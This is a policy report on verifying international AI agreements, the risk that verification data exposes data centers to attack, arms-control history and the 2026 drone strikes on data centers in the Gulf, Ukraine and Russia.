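# AI agreement verification and the risk of exposing data centers to attack

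## What an AI agreement would need to check, and what an attacker needs to know

Governments that signed an agreement limiting the development or use of artificial intelligence would want to know whether the other signatories were complying. Verification is any process for checking this. Most proposals focus on data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies and governments train and run AI, and would have each state open its own sites to some kind of outside scrutiny.

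Suppose a state gives a rival the address of its largest AI data center, the number of chips inside and a record of what those chips did over the past year. The rival can now check whether the site kept to an agreed limit, but it may also be better placed to bomb, sabotage or hack the site. Targeting intelligence is information that helps an attacker choose, reach or disable a site, or time an attack on it. A rival with satellites and spies will already have some of this before an agreement is signed. The relevant measure is therefore added exposure, which is what an attacker can learn from verification data beyond what it could learn without the agreement.

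People who study data center security already treat the sites as targets, and data centers were attacked in 2026. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists espionage, cyberattack, sabotage and kinetic warfare among the threats, because government and critical infrastructure increasingly depend on the systems these sites run. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares data centers to the airfields and missile silos on states' target lists during the Cold War.

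### Why compute is the thing to count

A frontier data center is a building or campus that can train or run the most capable AI models of its day. It holds tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, linked by fast cables so they can work together on one computation. Most of the rest of the site supplies the chips with power and cooling. "Compute" is the usual word for both the chips and the processing they do.

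AI also needs data and algorithms, but those are files, which are easy to copy and hide. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that compute is easier to control verifiably because it is a physical asset. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, rejected the alternatives to compute because electricity has too many other uses to account for all of it and stored data takes up too little space to find.

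Large sites matter so much because they can complete a large training run far faster than small ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI. It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations (single additions or multiplications) and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half its peak speed in eight-bit arithmetic, one H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 would need roughly two years to perform 10^24 operations. A cluster of 100,000 would need under three hours.

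A regime built on such numbers could leave small machine rooms unchecked but would need to monitor large sites almost continuously. It is less clear how long it could keep ignoring the small ones. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to spread training across many modest sites with little loss of efficiency, in which case there would be many more sites to check.

### What the parties would check

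Baker and colleagues use "Prover" for the party showing that it complies and "Verifier" for the party checking it. In a treaty between two states, each would play both roles. The Prover first declares its sites, chips and computations. The Verifier must then confirm that the declared uses of compute comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses.

For a declared training run, the Verifier has to establish that the chips did what the Prover reported. The Verifier also has to test the model or the data against the rules, because an accurate report could still describe something forbidden. A Prover could hide undeclared uses by running a secret job on known chips or by building a secret site.

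A violator will choose whichever of these routes carries the least risk of detection. If a regime would catch a false training report nine times in ten but a hidden data center only twice in ten, its chance of catching a determined violator is about two in ten. Baker and colleagues make this point to help designers find weak links. It also means that a state cannot protect itself by refusing the most revealing kind of check and expecting the others to compensate.

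The demand for detail comes from the search for secret jobs on known chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. The data center keeps a register of what its chips did, the Verifier tests the entries, and the Prover then has to show that the chip-hours left over are too few for a violation. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the Verifier can confirm 70 million of them, the remaining 2 million are enough, at the speed assumed above, for about 7 × 10^24 operations, seven times the threshold for the draft treaty's ban. To rule out a single banned run, the Verifier would have to account for more than 99.6% of the site's time. A higher threshold would leave more slack, but a Verifier that has to account for nearly all of the time will want a great deal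 of detail about what the chips did.

States can do part of this alone. National technical means are a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites and signals intelligence, which need no consent from the state observed. They can pick up construction and power lines. They are much weaker on what the chips inside are computing, which is why Harack and colleagues think unilateral methods are of limited use for rules about computation. The rest has to come from the Prover, through five channels:

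- **Site lists:** each party declares where its large data centers are and how many chips of which types they hold.
- **Inspectors:** people working for the other party or for an international body visit a site, count its chips and look for anything undeclared.
- **Stored records:** the verifying body keeps the declarations, inspection reports and logs that it has collected, possibly for years.
- **Monitoring devices:** cameras, power meters and taps on the cables between chips take measurements at the site while nobody is visiting.
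- **Workload attestation:** the chips, or hardware attached to them, produce signed or otherwise checkable evidence of what computation they performed.

Verifiers could also interview staff and encourage whistleblowers, both of which Baker and colleagues include in their six layers of verification. What staff and whistleblowers know about a site would also matter to an attacker, but it does not arrive as a continuous flow of data, as the other five do.

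### What an attacker needs

An attacker has to decide which site is worth attacking and know where it is. To do lasting damage, it would also want to know which contents are hard to replace, since a state can repair a roof much faster than it can obtain tens of thousands of scarce chips. Losing a data center does more harm in a crisis, when armed forces or hospitals may be relying on it. Losing one during a long training run does less harm than it might seem, if the developer has been saving copies of the unfinished model elsewhere. Finally, the attacker needs a way to reach the site, whether from the air, by entering the building or through the network.

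Judged against that list, the three facts in the opening example are not equally useful to an attacker. The address may be the least useful. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article on the lessons of arms control for AI, describes data centers and their power sources as visible physical infrastructure. A capable rival will already have found most of the big ones. The chip count is harder to judge from outside and helps an attacker rank sites. The activity record could be more useful than either, because it may show which of several similar buildings does the work that matters, and when. None of the three gives the attacker a way in. Details of layout, equipment and routine are more likely to come from inspectors and monitoring devices.

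How much this matters depends on the kind of attack. Someone planning a missile or drone strike needs coordinates and a rough idea of which structures to hit, but doesn't need to know about the software. Sabotage works through people or objects that already have a reason to be on the site, such as a bribed employee or equipment altered before delivery, so a saboteur wants to know about staff and suppliers. A cyberattack requires a connection and a flaw, and the attacker may prepare it long in advance from another continent. Detailed knowledge of the site's hardware and software would make the flaw easier to find. Verification also affects the risk of sabotage and cyberattacks in another way, by putting outsiders and their equipment inside the building.

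Stealing a model is different from attacking a data center, although writers on verification give theft far more attention. A thief wants the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and would usually prefer that the data center keep running as usual. Theft is relevant here only where it uses the same access as an attack. An intruder with enough access to a network to copy a model may also be able to shut machines down.

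Which data look dangerous depends on whether the fear is theft or attack. Baker and colleagues regard declarations about the *use* of compute as highly sensitive, because these would contain weights and algorithms, and declarations about the *ownership* of compute as less so. That ranking is right if the fear is theft, but weights are of little help to someone who wants to destroy a data center, and a list of sites with chip counts is more useful. In a footnote, Baker and colleagues grant that an adversary could use ownership declarations to set military targets, but reply that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were. They add that deterrence and shielding could reduce the danger. How far the nuclear comparison applies depends a good deal on who ends up with the list.

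The treaty partner receives the data by design. If it is a great power, it has satellites and intelligence services, so a site list may add little to what it knows. It is also the recipient best able to exploit finer detail, but it has declared its own sites too and has something to lose in a conflict. A third state, outside the agreement or a minor party to it, would have to steal the data, buy it or get it from an ally. It could learn much more from the same list, and it may have few data centers of its own at risk. A non-state group is unlikely to have long-range missiles, but it could use a small drone or a sympathetic employee, and threats of retaliation may not deter it. For such a group, details of who works at a site and how its entrances are guarded could matter more than anything a satellite can see.

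### Where things stand in December 2026

No AI agreement with inspections exists. The leaders of the United States and China have reached a few limited understandings. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit that produced these plans ended without a formal AI agreement. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

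Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said both sides also wanted a human involved before any major military operation begins, AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how that would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The promise would be hard to check anyway. Harack and colleagues think five years of serious effort would make rules on data center computations verifiable, but would make detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons only partly verifiable. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in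 mid-December.

The proposals go much further than the diplomacy. Scher and colleagues would gather chips into declared sites and, at first, give inspectors ongoing physical access to them. They list leaks of sensitive information among the plan's drawbacks. In *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan, say that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centers that states could declare, and that the initial monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars. Daley outlines a more modest plan in which the two countries would give each other advance notice of large training runs. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request managed access (inspection under agreed limits,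 such as escorts and restricted routes) when the evidence looked wrong.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes both American and Chinese researchers, sort the options into oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that some mechanisms are more mature than others. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says more bluntly in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools are not ready. In David's view, governments that agreed to a training pause now would probably have to switch off their data centers and check on one another with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow them to restart the sites.

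Any treaty signed soon would therefore depend on inspectors walking through buildings, an old method that reveals a lot about the sites they visit. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that any such system still requires each side to trust the other not to use inspections to collect intelligence.

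## Why information that proves compliance can also help an attack

Friedman's worry about inspections is much older than AI. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned missiles can also see how well the base is defended. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security trade-off, in which information that proves compliance may also give the Verifier a military advantage. They think it is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit arms, even though arms races leave both sides poorer. Harack and colleagues put this trade-off first on their list of challenges for AI verification.

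### The model

Coe and Vaynman imagine two states bargaining over something both want, such as territory or influence, worth 1 in each period. State A, the Verifier, monitors state B, the Prover, which could arm. The bargaining goes on indefinitely, but each state values the next period slightly less than the present one, by a factor δ.

In every period, A either starts a conflict or offers B a share. Conflict here covers invasion, limited strikes, sanctions, attempts to topple B's government and an arms race. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict. If B accepts, it can still secretly try to build new arms. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, everyone can see that it has, and B can demand a larger share from then on.

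If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τc while B is closed and A has only its satellites, spies and intercepted messages. If B opens up, the probability rises to τo. But opening up also changes how a conflict would go. W is what a state would get out of a conflict, followed by one letter for the situation (c for closed, o for open, n for newly armed) and one for the state. When B opens up, A's value can rise from WcA to WoA, because A may now know what to hit, and B's can fall from WcB to WoB.

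Without a deal, B stays closed and tries to arm, and A either tolerates this or starts a conflict. Coe and Vaynman explain in their online appendix that B stays closed only because opening up would make it easier to beat. B has no motive to hide its arming, since in the model A knows that B will arm anyway.

In a deal, B promises not to arm and A makes more generous offers in return. A "closed deal" relies on national technical means alone, while an "open deal" also needs B's cooperation. An open deal has to meet two conditions. The transparency condition ensures that B will not cheat in secret:

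δ[λ + τo(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[WnB − VpB]

The right-hand side is B's temptation to arm. WnB is what conflict would be worth to B once it had new arms, and VpB is what B gets if A punishes it. The left-hand side is what B risks. S, the surplus from keeping the deal, is the value of lasting peace, 1/(1 − δ), minus the two states' combined payoff under punishment (VpA + VpB). A can offer B at most S as a reward for complying. B loses the reward if its attempt to arm succeeds, because A then sees the new arms, or if the attempt fails and A detects it.

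The punishment depends on how much A has learned. If A prefers attacking an open B to returning to no deal, it attacks, and VpA and VpB equal WoA and WoB. Otherwise, they equal the no-deal values, VcA and VcB.

The security condition ensures that neither side prefers to break the deal openly:

1 + δWoA − k + δ[λWnB + (1 − λ)VcB] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

A could use what it has learned to attack in the next period, which is worth δWoA. B could expel the inspectors and start arming, which costs k and brings WnB if it works or VcB if it doesn't. The current period, whose value the two have already divided, adds 1. If all this adds up to more than 1/(1 − δ), peace does not produce enough to keep both in the deal.

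More openness makes the transparency condition easier to meet, but it also raises WoA, which makes the security condition harder to meet. The deal then fails because A would rather attack than honor it, and B foresees this and refuses to open up.

### A worked example

These numbers are invented to show how the conditions interact. They do not come from Coe and Vaynman, and nobody has measured them for a real negotiation.

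| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight on the next period | 0.9 |
| k | Cost to B of trying to arm | 0.1 |
| λ | Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.2 |
| WnB | B's value from conflict once newly armed | 8 |
| VcA, VcB | What A and B get without a deal | 5 and 4 |
| τc | Chance of detection while B is closed | 0.3 |

Lasting peace is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Without a deal, A and B get a total of 9, because A would start a conflict rather than let B arm. The surplus S is therefore 10 − 9 = 1.

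The example needs one more number, s, for how quickly openness shifts the military balance. Let WoA = 5 + s(τo − 0.3) and WoB = 4 − s(τo − 0.3), so that B loses whatever A gains from looking inside.

On their own, A's satellites and spies give it a detection probability of 0.3, but a closed deal would need at least 0.61. If inspections revealed nothing of military use (s = 0), any detection probability of at least 0.61 would support an open deal.

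With s = 0.5, the transparency condition requires τo to be at least 0.66 and the security condition caps it at 0.92, which leaves the parties plenty of room to design an inspection system. With s = 1, the minimum rises to 0.71 and the cap falls to 0.61, so no level of openness meets both conditions. This happens once s passes 0.8.

The cap is calculated as follows. Continued peace after the current period is worth 9. B could get 4.22 by expelling the inspectors and arming, which leaves 4.78 for A. A will accept that only if conflict in the next period is worth no more than 4.78/0.9, or 5.31, to A. At s = 1, conflict is worth that much to A when the detection probability reaches 0.61.

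Now suppose A gets better satellites, which raise τc from 0.3 to 0.5 without changing what either side would get without a deal. That is still too low for a closed deal, but inspections now add less to what A knows. Even with s = 1, an open deal works for any τo between about 0.65 and 0.81, because added exposure is what matters in the model too.

Coe and Vaynman's appendix covers treaties in which each state is both A and B. The result is much the same, with no deal if the trade-off is too severe for either state.

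The model leaves out third parties, which is a serious gap here. A militant group that stole the inspection data would make B less safe without giving A any new reason to attack, and neither condition covers that case. Coe and Vaynman mention third parties only as a possible remedy, suggesting that a neutral body could carry out inspections and report only whether B had complied. B would have to trust that A could not infiltrate that body, as the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq.

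### Warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on the great powers between the world wars, the superpowers during the Cold War, and Iraq after 1990. They chose cases that differ widely in period, weapons and type of state, and that together let them test all three outcomes the model predicts: a closed deal, an open deal and no deal.

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships but provided for no inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in plain view, and the British Admiralty thought inspections unnecessary because there could be no real doubt about the facts.

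The same governments never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. A factory that made civilian aircraft could soon switch to bombers, so checking compliance would have required inspections. These could have worked, as the Allies had found when they supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War. But Britain would not accept inspections at home because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which the Admiralty thought was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. The United States feared that inspections would show Japan too much about American defenses in the Philippines.

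During the Cold War, both sides worried that inspections could expose targets. According to a top secret paper prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1963, which Coe and Vaynman quote in their appendix, the main Soviet objection to inspectors was military, since "territorial access might yield additional target information" and help the United States strike Soviet forces. American officials had similar fears. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both countries' missiles and bombers at existing levels, with extensive inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. US officials had privately concluded that inspections of some production plants were not in the American interest either.

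The two countries did limit missile forces in the SALT I agreement of 1972. By then satellites could count launch silos, and Washington dropped its demand for inspections. The freeze would have capped missiles, which satellites could not count reliably. SALT I instead capped the silos and submarine launchers that held them. Negotiators on AI might similarly write rules about whatever a Verifier can check with the least risk, even if that is not quite what they care about.

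The talks on intermediate-range missiles faced the problem most like that of inspecting a data center. These missiles were small and mobile, so satellites were not enough to verify an agreement. In the first round, in the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". Moscow refused, and American officials gradually realized that the rule would apply to the United States too. Some called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the plant that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA wanted to drop on-site inspections altogether.

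In the second round, the negotiators narrowed what inspectors would see. One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages, but their second stages differed in size. American engineers designed an X-ray-type sensor for the factory gate that could measure the second stage inside its closed canister. US officials accepted that the Soviets could still hide some violations. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

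### Was it really domestic politics?

Many earlier scholars thought that arms control failed mainly because of domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that politics makes agreement difficult only because monitoring is dangerous. In their account, hawks and doves disagree about how likely the other side is to cheat and how much cheating would matter, but if monitoring carried no risk, a government could satisfy its hawks by agreeing to as much monitoring as they wanted.

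The reply is sound within the model but works less well for the INF Treaty, which is probably their best case. No Soviet secret became less sensitive between the two rounds. The narrower American proposal helped, but Soviet political leaders also changed their judgment because they concluded that officers were resisting inspections to hide disorder and incompetence. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Akhromeev, warned that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", but the politicians outvoted him. Foreign minister Shevardnadze later wrote that opposition to inspections was largely an effort to hide weaknesses.

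Coe and Vaynman can say that their theory is about how severe the trade-off looks to the people in charge. But that perceived severity is hard to know in advance, and analysts risk inferring it from the refusal it is meant to explain. Negotiating positions are also a poor guide. Coe and Vaynman themselves write that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, confident that Moscow would say no.

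They also report that the arms races in their three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but we can't infer from it how many other negotiations failed for the same reason. Internal documents from several sides show that governments worried about this trade-off and changed their proposals because of it, though it is less certain whether the trade-off decided the outcomes.

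### Where data centers fit

The model takes the severity of the trade-off as given. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces it to two properties of the technology that an agreement limits. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If they look alike, a Verifier has to look more closely. The second is integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If that use is widespread, a close look also reveals a lot about other things.

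Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapons technologies by these variables. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Used widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Agreements with various kinds of monitoring. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, with no inspections or restricted ones. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Some agreements, narrow in scope or with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and satellites after 1970. Almost no agreements. |

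They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The only agreement there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems. Anti-satellite weapons are also in that corner. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so the superpowers could not verify a ban without inspecting spacecraft. By the 1980s, the same kinds of spacecraft supported so many military and commercial activities that the Reagan administration judged the disclosure from inspections an unacceptable risk.

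Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall in the dead zone and that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". Their reasoning is about military AI systems, whose purpose is hidden in code, and it applies less clearly to data centers, which are not in their data set. They left out components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only support other weapons, in part because including them would have biased the results toward their theory.

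The two variables give a more mixed answer for data centers. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's physical properties, how states develop it, how they deploy it and how fast they can convert it from civilian to military use. The size and power supply of a large AI data center make it hard to mistake for a warehouse, but it is very easy to mistake for another AI data center. The same chips can train a customer service model or a military one, and switching between them may only require loading different software. So a rule about how many chips a country has, and where, resembles the limits on battleships, while a rule about what the chips compute is more like a ban on cyber weapons. The kind of rule negotiators choose will largely determine how much the Prover has to reveal.

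States can partly choose how closely AI computing is integrated with other civilian and military activities. Nuclear plants mostly stand apart from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, and Vaynman and Volpe think this is why states let inspectors into them. A big cloud data center might serve shops, hospitals and an intelligence agency from the same halls. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping AI chips at separate sites from other computing and from sensitive military facilities. They consider the separation from other computing highly feasible within one or two years. Coe and Vaynman see the same logic in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Easy access to those bases could have given the United States valuable targeting information.

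These proposals do not discuss a drawback of separating AI chips from other computing. A building that holds only AI chips is safer to open to inspectors, but attacking it would also disrupt fewer other services. An attacker who would hesitate to shut down a hospital's records might be more willing to attack a site that only trains models.

Military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for space rockets and nuclear missiles. By the early 1970s its missiles sat in underground silos, while its space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch centers. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change made SALT I possible and that better satellites had little to do with it. Their account conflicts with the one Vaynman gave with Coe four years earlier, although in the model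 either better satellites or more distinguishable missiles would raise τc. The newer account is more encouraging for AI because it means that states could make data centers easier to check by building them differently.

### Better monitoring and better spying

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that whether better monitoring technology makes agreements easier depends on how the Verifier uses it. Better satellites help because they can observe more without anyone's consent, and so don't add to what the agreement exposes. Tools that need the Prover's consent help only if they offer what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, meaning that the Verifier can prove to the Prover what a tool collects and what it does not. A fixed camera does this fairly well. A human inspector does it badly, because the host can confiscate the inspector's notes but cannot check what the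 inspector remembers.

Vaynman also considers how concealment affects inspections. A state that becomes better at hiding things can protect secrets unrelated to the agreement, which makes inspections less risky. But it can also hide violations, so the other side will want more inspections.

Vaynman assesses small satellites, drones, 3D printing and AI as monitoring technologies, ranks AI the worst of the four, and concludes that overall its use makes agreements less likely. States keep their algorithms secret, and even the owner of a neural network may be unable to explain how it reaches a conclusion, so the Prover can't tell which data are harmless to reveal. Vaynman also counted unreliability against AI, because in 2021 image recognition still failed in strange ways. AI systems have since become far more capable, which makes reliability less of a concern but makes it harder for the Prover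 to control what it reveals, since a better system can infer more from the same data.

### Does the problem feed on itself?

Daley combines these arguments into a feedback loop. A state that fears espionage restricts the data it hands over, so the other side becomes less sure that the state is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stronger proof. That requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the fear of espionage worse. Daley argues that AI speeds up this loop. Better analysis catches more violations but also extracts more secrets from innocent-looking data, and the Prover has to allow for what future systems might find in data the Verifier has kept. Training methods also improve, so a training run below the agreed limit may produce the kind of model the limit was supposed to prevent.

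History supports each link separately. In the interwar and Cold War cases, states restricted access because they feared spies. Daley takes the political link from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A country can muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large enough cavity. This was possible, but its practicality depended on assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents of a test ban chose the most alarming ones. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, but neither number was based on seismology.

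Daley gives no example of the whole loop repeating and intensifying, and some of the history is evidence against it. The 1963 talks ended with a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, where verification was hardest. In the INF talks, the United States asked for less access in the second round than in the first. Negotiators can escape the loop by narrowing the agreement or tolerating more doubt. The loop describes a real danger, but whether it would dominate talks about AI is conjecture.

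The claim that stronger monitoring can shrink the room for agreement also holds only in some cases. In the worked example, raising τc from 0.3 to 0.5 lets the parties tolerate an s of up to about 1.65 instead of 0.8. If better AI analysis improved A's own intelligence by that much, the same analysis would have to roughly double what each inspection reveals to cancel the gain. Daley could be right that it would, but nobody has measured either effect for data centers.

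Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. Monitoring should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, both technically and institutionally, and the Prover should be able to check what the Verifier collected, kept and passed on. This builds on Vaynman's demonstrable control but applies to a whole verification system instead of a single tool. It would involve testing how much information leaks when a Verifier asks many questions and combines the answers with other sources. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

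The sensor at the Soviet missile factory is a good precedent because inspectors could use it to answer a narrow question without seeing the rest of the missile. The Soviets later accused the Americans of collecting images several centimeters larger than the agreement allowed. The complaint shows how closely a Prover will watch such a device. It also suggests that Soviet officials could see what the device recorded, as filterability requires. But a missile's second stage has fixed dimensions, while a data center constantly produces new records, and even summary records may reveal more as they accumulate.

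For AI, Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but concedes that it does not show a whole regime could withstand a hostile state. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a design with a similar aim. Government or military data centers would have no connection to outside networks and would release only minimal, checkable statements that they had complied. These statements would cover only sites with the special hardware, which a secret data center would not have.

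Filtering would also protect information about a data center's work far better than the coordinates that an airstrike needs. A system might confirm that a training run stayed under a limit without revealing what the model was for, but it cannot confirm that a building holds no undeclared chips without identifying the building. Vaynman similarly argues that a state that lets others verify that a weapon is absent from its military bases has to say where the bases are, and that no technology can change that.

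## Attacks on data centers in 2026 and what the attackers needed to know

In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centers from the air. No AI agreement existed, so none of them had a declared site list or an inspector's report. Their attacks show how much an attacker can do without verification data, and any estimate of how much verification would increase exposure to attack has to use that as its baseline.

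### The Gulf

In March, early in the war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power. Amazon told customers that the strikes had damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that fire suppression had caused water damage. In April, Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again, as Tangermann (2026) reported in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*.

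Amazon divides each region into "availability zones", each made up of one or more data centers. A customer that keeps copies in several zones can survive the loss of one. The Iranian strikes damaged several zones at once, which Amazon said was more than its services were designed to withstand.

On September 15, six months after the first strikes, Amazon said that it could not restore some of the data. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the loss as data stored only at two of the facilities, while Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* reports losses in one zone in the UAE and every zone in Bahrain, with recovery still unfinished in two more UAE zones. Amazon said most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

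In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed. Iran has explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, an AI campus originally planned to cover ten square miles. The UAE is reportedly reviewing the project.

### Russia and Ukraine

Russia hit data centers in Kyiv on three consecutive days from September 23, according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure*. The first day's strikes disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households. Strikes the next night destroyed a data center that housed equipment for the hosting company MiroHost. Another operator, Datagroup, kept its services running from backup sites, but Cosmonova had to shut down its data center, which interrupted several television channels. NV dates the Cosmonova strike to September 25, while Meduza's *Russia keeps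 attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) dates it to September 26.

Ukraine struck back in October. Its main target was Yandex, which runs Russia's dominant search engine and taxi, payment and cloud services that much of the country relies on. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) describes the damage to the three Yandex sites. Ukraine also hit a data center belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026) reports.

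| Date | Site | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Yandex, Ryazan region | Fire; all operations stopped |
| October 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules out of action |
| October 11 | Yandex, Vladimir region | All operations stopped |
| October 14 | Sberbank, Saratov region | Damage to a building still under construction |

On the first day, connectivity on Yandex's network fell to about 70% of normal, Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*. Over the following days, Russians had trouble calling taxis, paying for things and reading their email. Yandex had practiced for the loss of a site by shutting down one of its six data centers and moving the work to the other five. The third strike used up Yandex's spare capacity, and the company told cloud customers to arrange backups with its competitors. Industry sources estimated that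 replacing the damaged equipment would take up to six months, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026).

The effect on Sberbank is less clear. The bank confirmed the attack and said all its services were working normally. According to Meduza's *Users start reporting outages in Sberbank services after Ukrainian drone attack* (2026), complaints about its services rose sharply the same day in Moscow, St. Petersburg and several other regions. The building was not due for completion until 2027 and should not have been handling payments, so the outages may have had another cause.

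By mid-November, the strikes had reached data centers in six regions and pushed Russian cloud servers to 90% of capacity, according to *Russian companies are allegedly looking abroad for data centers* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Russia suffered more than Ukraine, partly because the two countries had arranged their computing differently. DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026), from a research group at Aalto University and Oxford, points out that Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022. Russia's critical systems stayed in domestic data centers because of sanctions and its own digital sovereignty policies. Ukraine also has thousands of internet providers, so losing any one building matters less.

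The 2026 attacks mostly hit ordinary cloud computing. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the Yandex strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race, because Russia is years behind the leaders. Nobody has yet bombed a site that was training one of the world's best models, and the largest American and Chinese sites are much harder for an enemy drone to reach. The attacks are good evidence of how attackers find data centers, but weaker evidence of what a rival would gain by destroying a site that trains frontier models.

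### How did they choose their targets?

The reporting contains much more about why each side attacked data centers than about how its planners chose which ones to hit. Ukraine called its strikes a response to Russia's. Russia's defense ministry said that Ukrainian data centers "process and transmit intelligence data" for Ukraine's armed forces, although a Ukrainian member of parliament who oversees cybersecurity said there was no evidence of damage to military communications. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group cited by NV, thinks Russia wanted to hurt Ukraine's economy because Russian ground offensives had failed.

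On September 28, ten days before the first Yandex strike, InternetUA's *Українські хакери "полюють" на датацентри РФ* (2026) reported that Ukrainian hacktivists had published a map of Russian data centers compiled from open sources. It did not say that the armed forces had used the map to choose sites, and by then Ukraine's military had years of practice at finding targets in Russia.

The locations of Yandex's three supercomputers also hint that Ukraine chose its targets deliberately, but they fall well short of showing it. All three were at sites that Ukraine struck. Two were in the first building hit, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026), so the third was at one of the other two sites. If Ukraine had picked three of Yandex's six data centers at random, it would have had a one-in-five chance of hitting both supercomputer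 sites, because only four of the 20 possible combinations include both. Antoniuk counts five Yandex data centers, which would make the chance three in ten. The two sites may also have been simply the biggest or the easiest to reach.

The Council on Foreign Relations cites a post on Yandex's own blog for the supercomputers' location, so if Ukraine was targeting them, it could have found them from public information.

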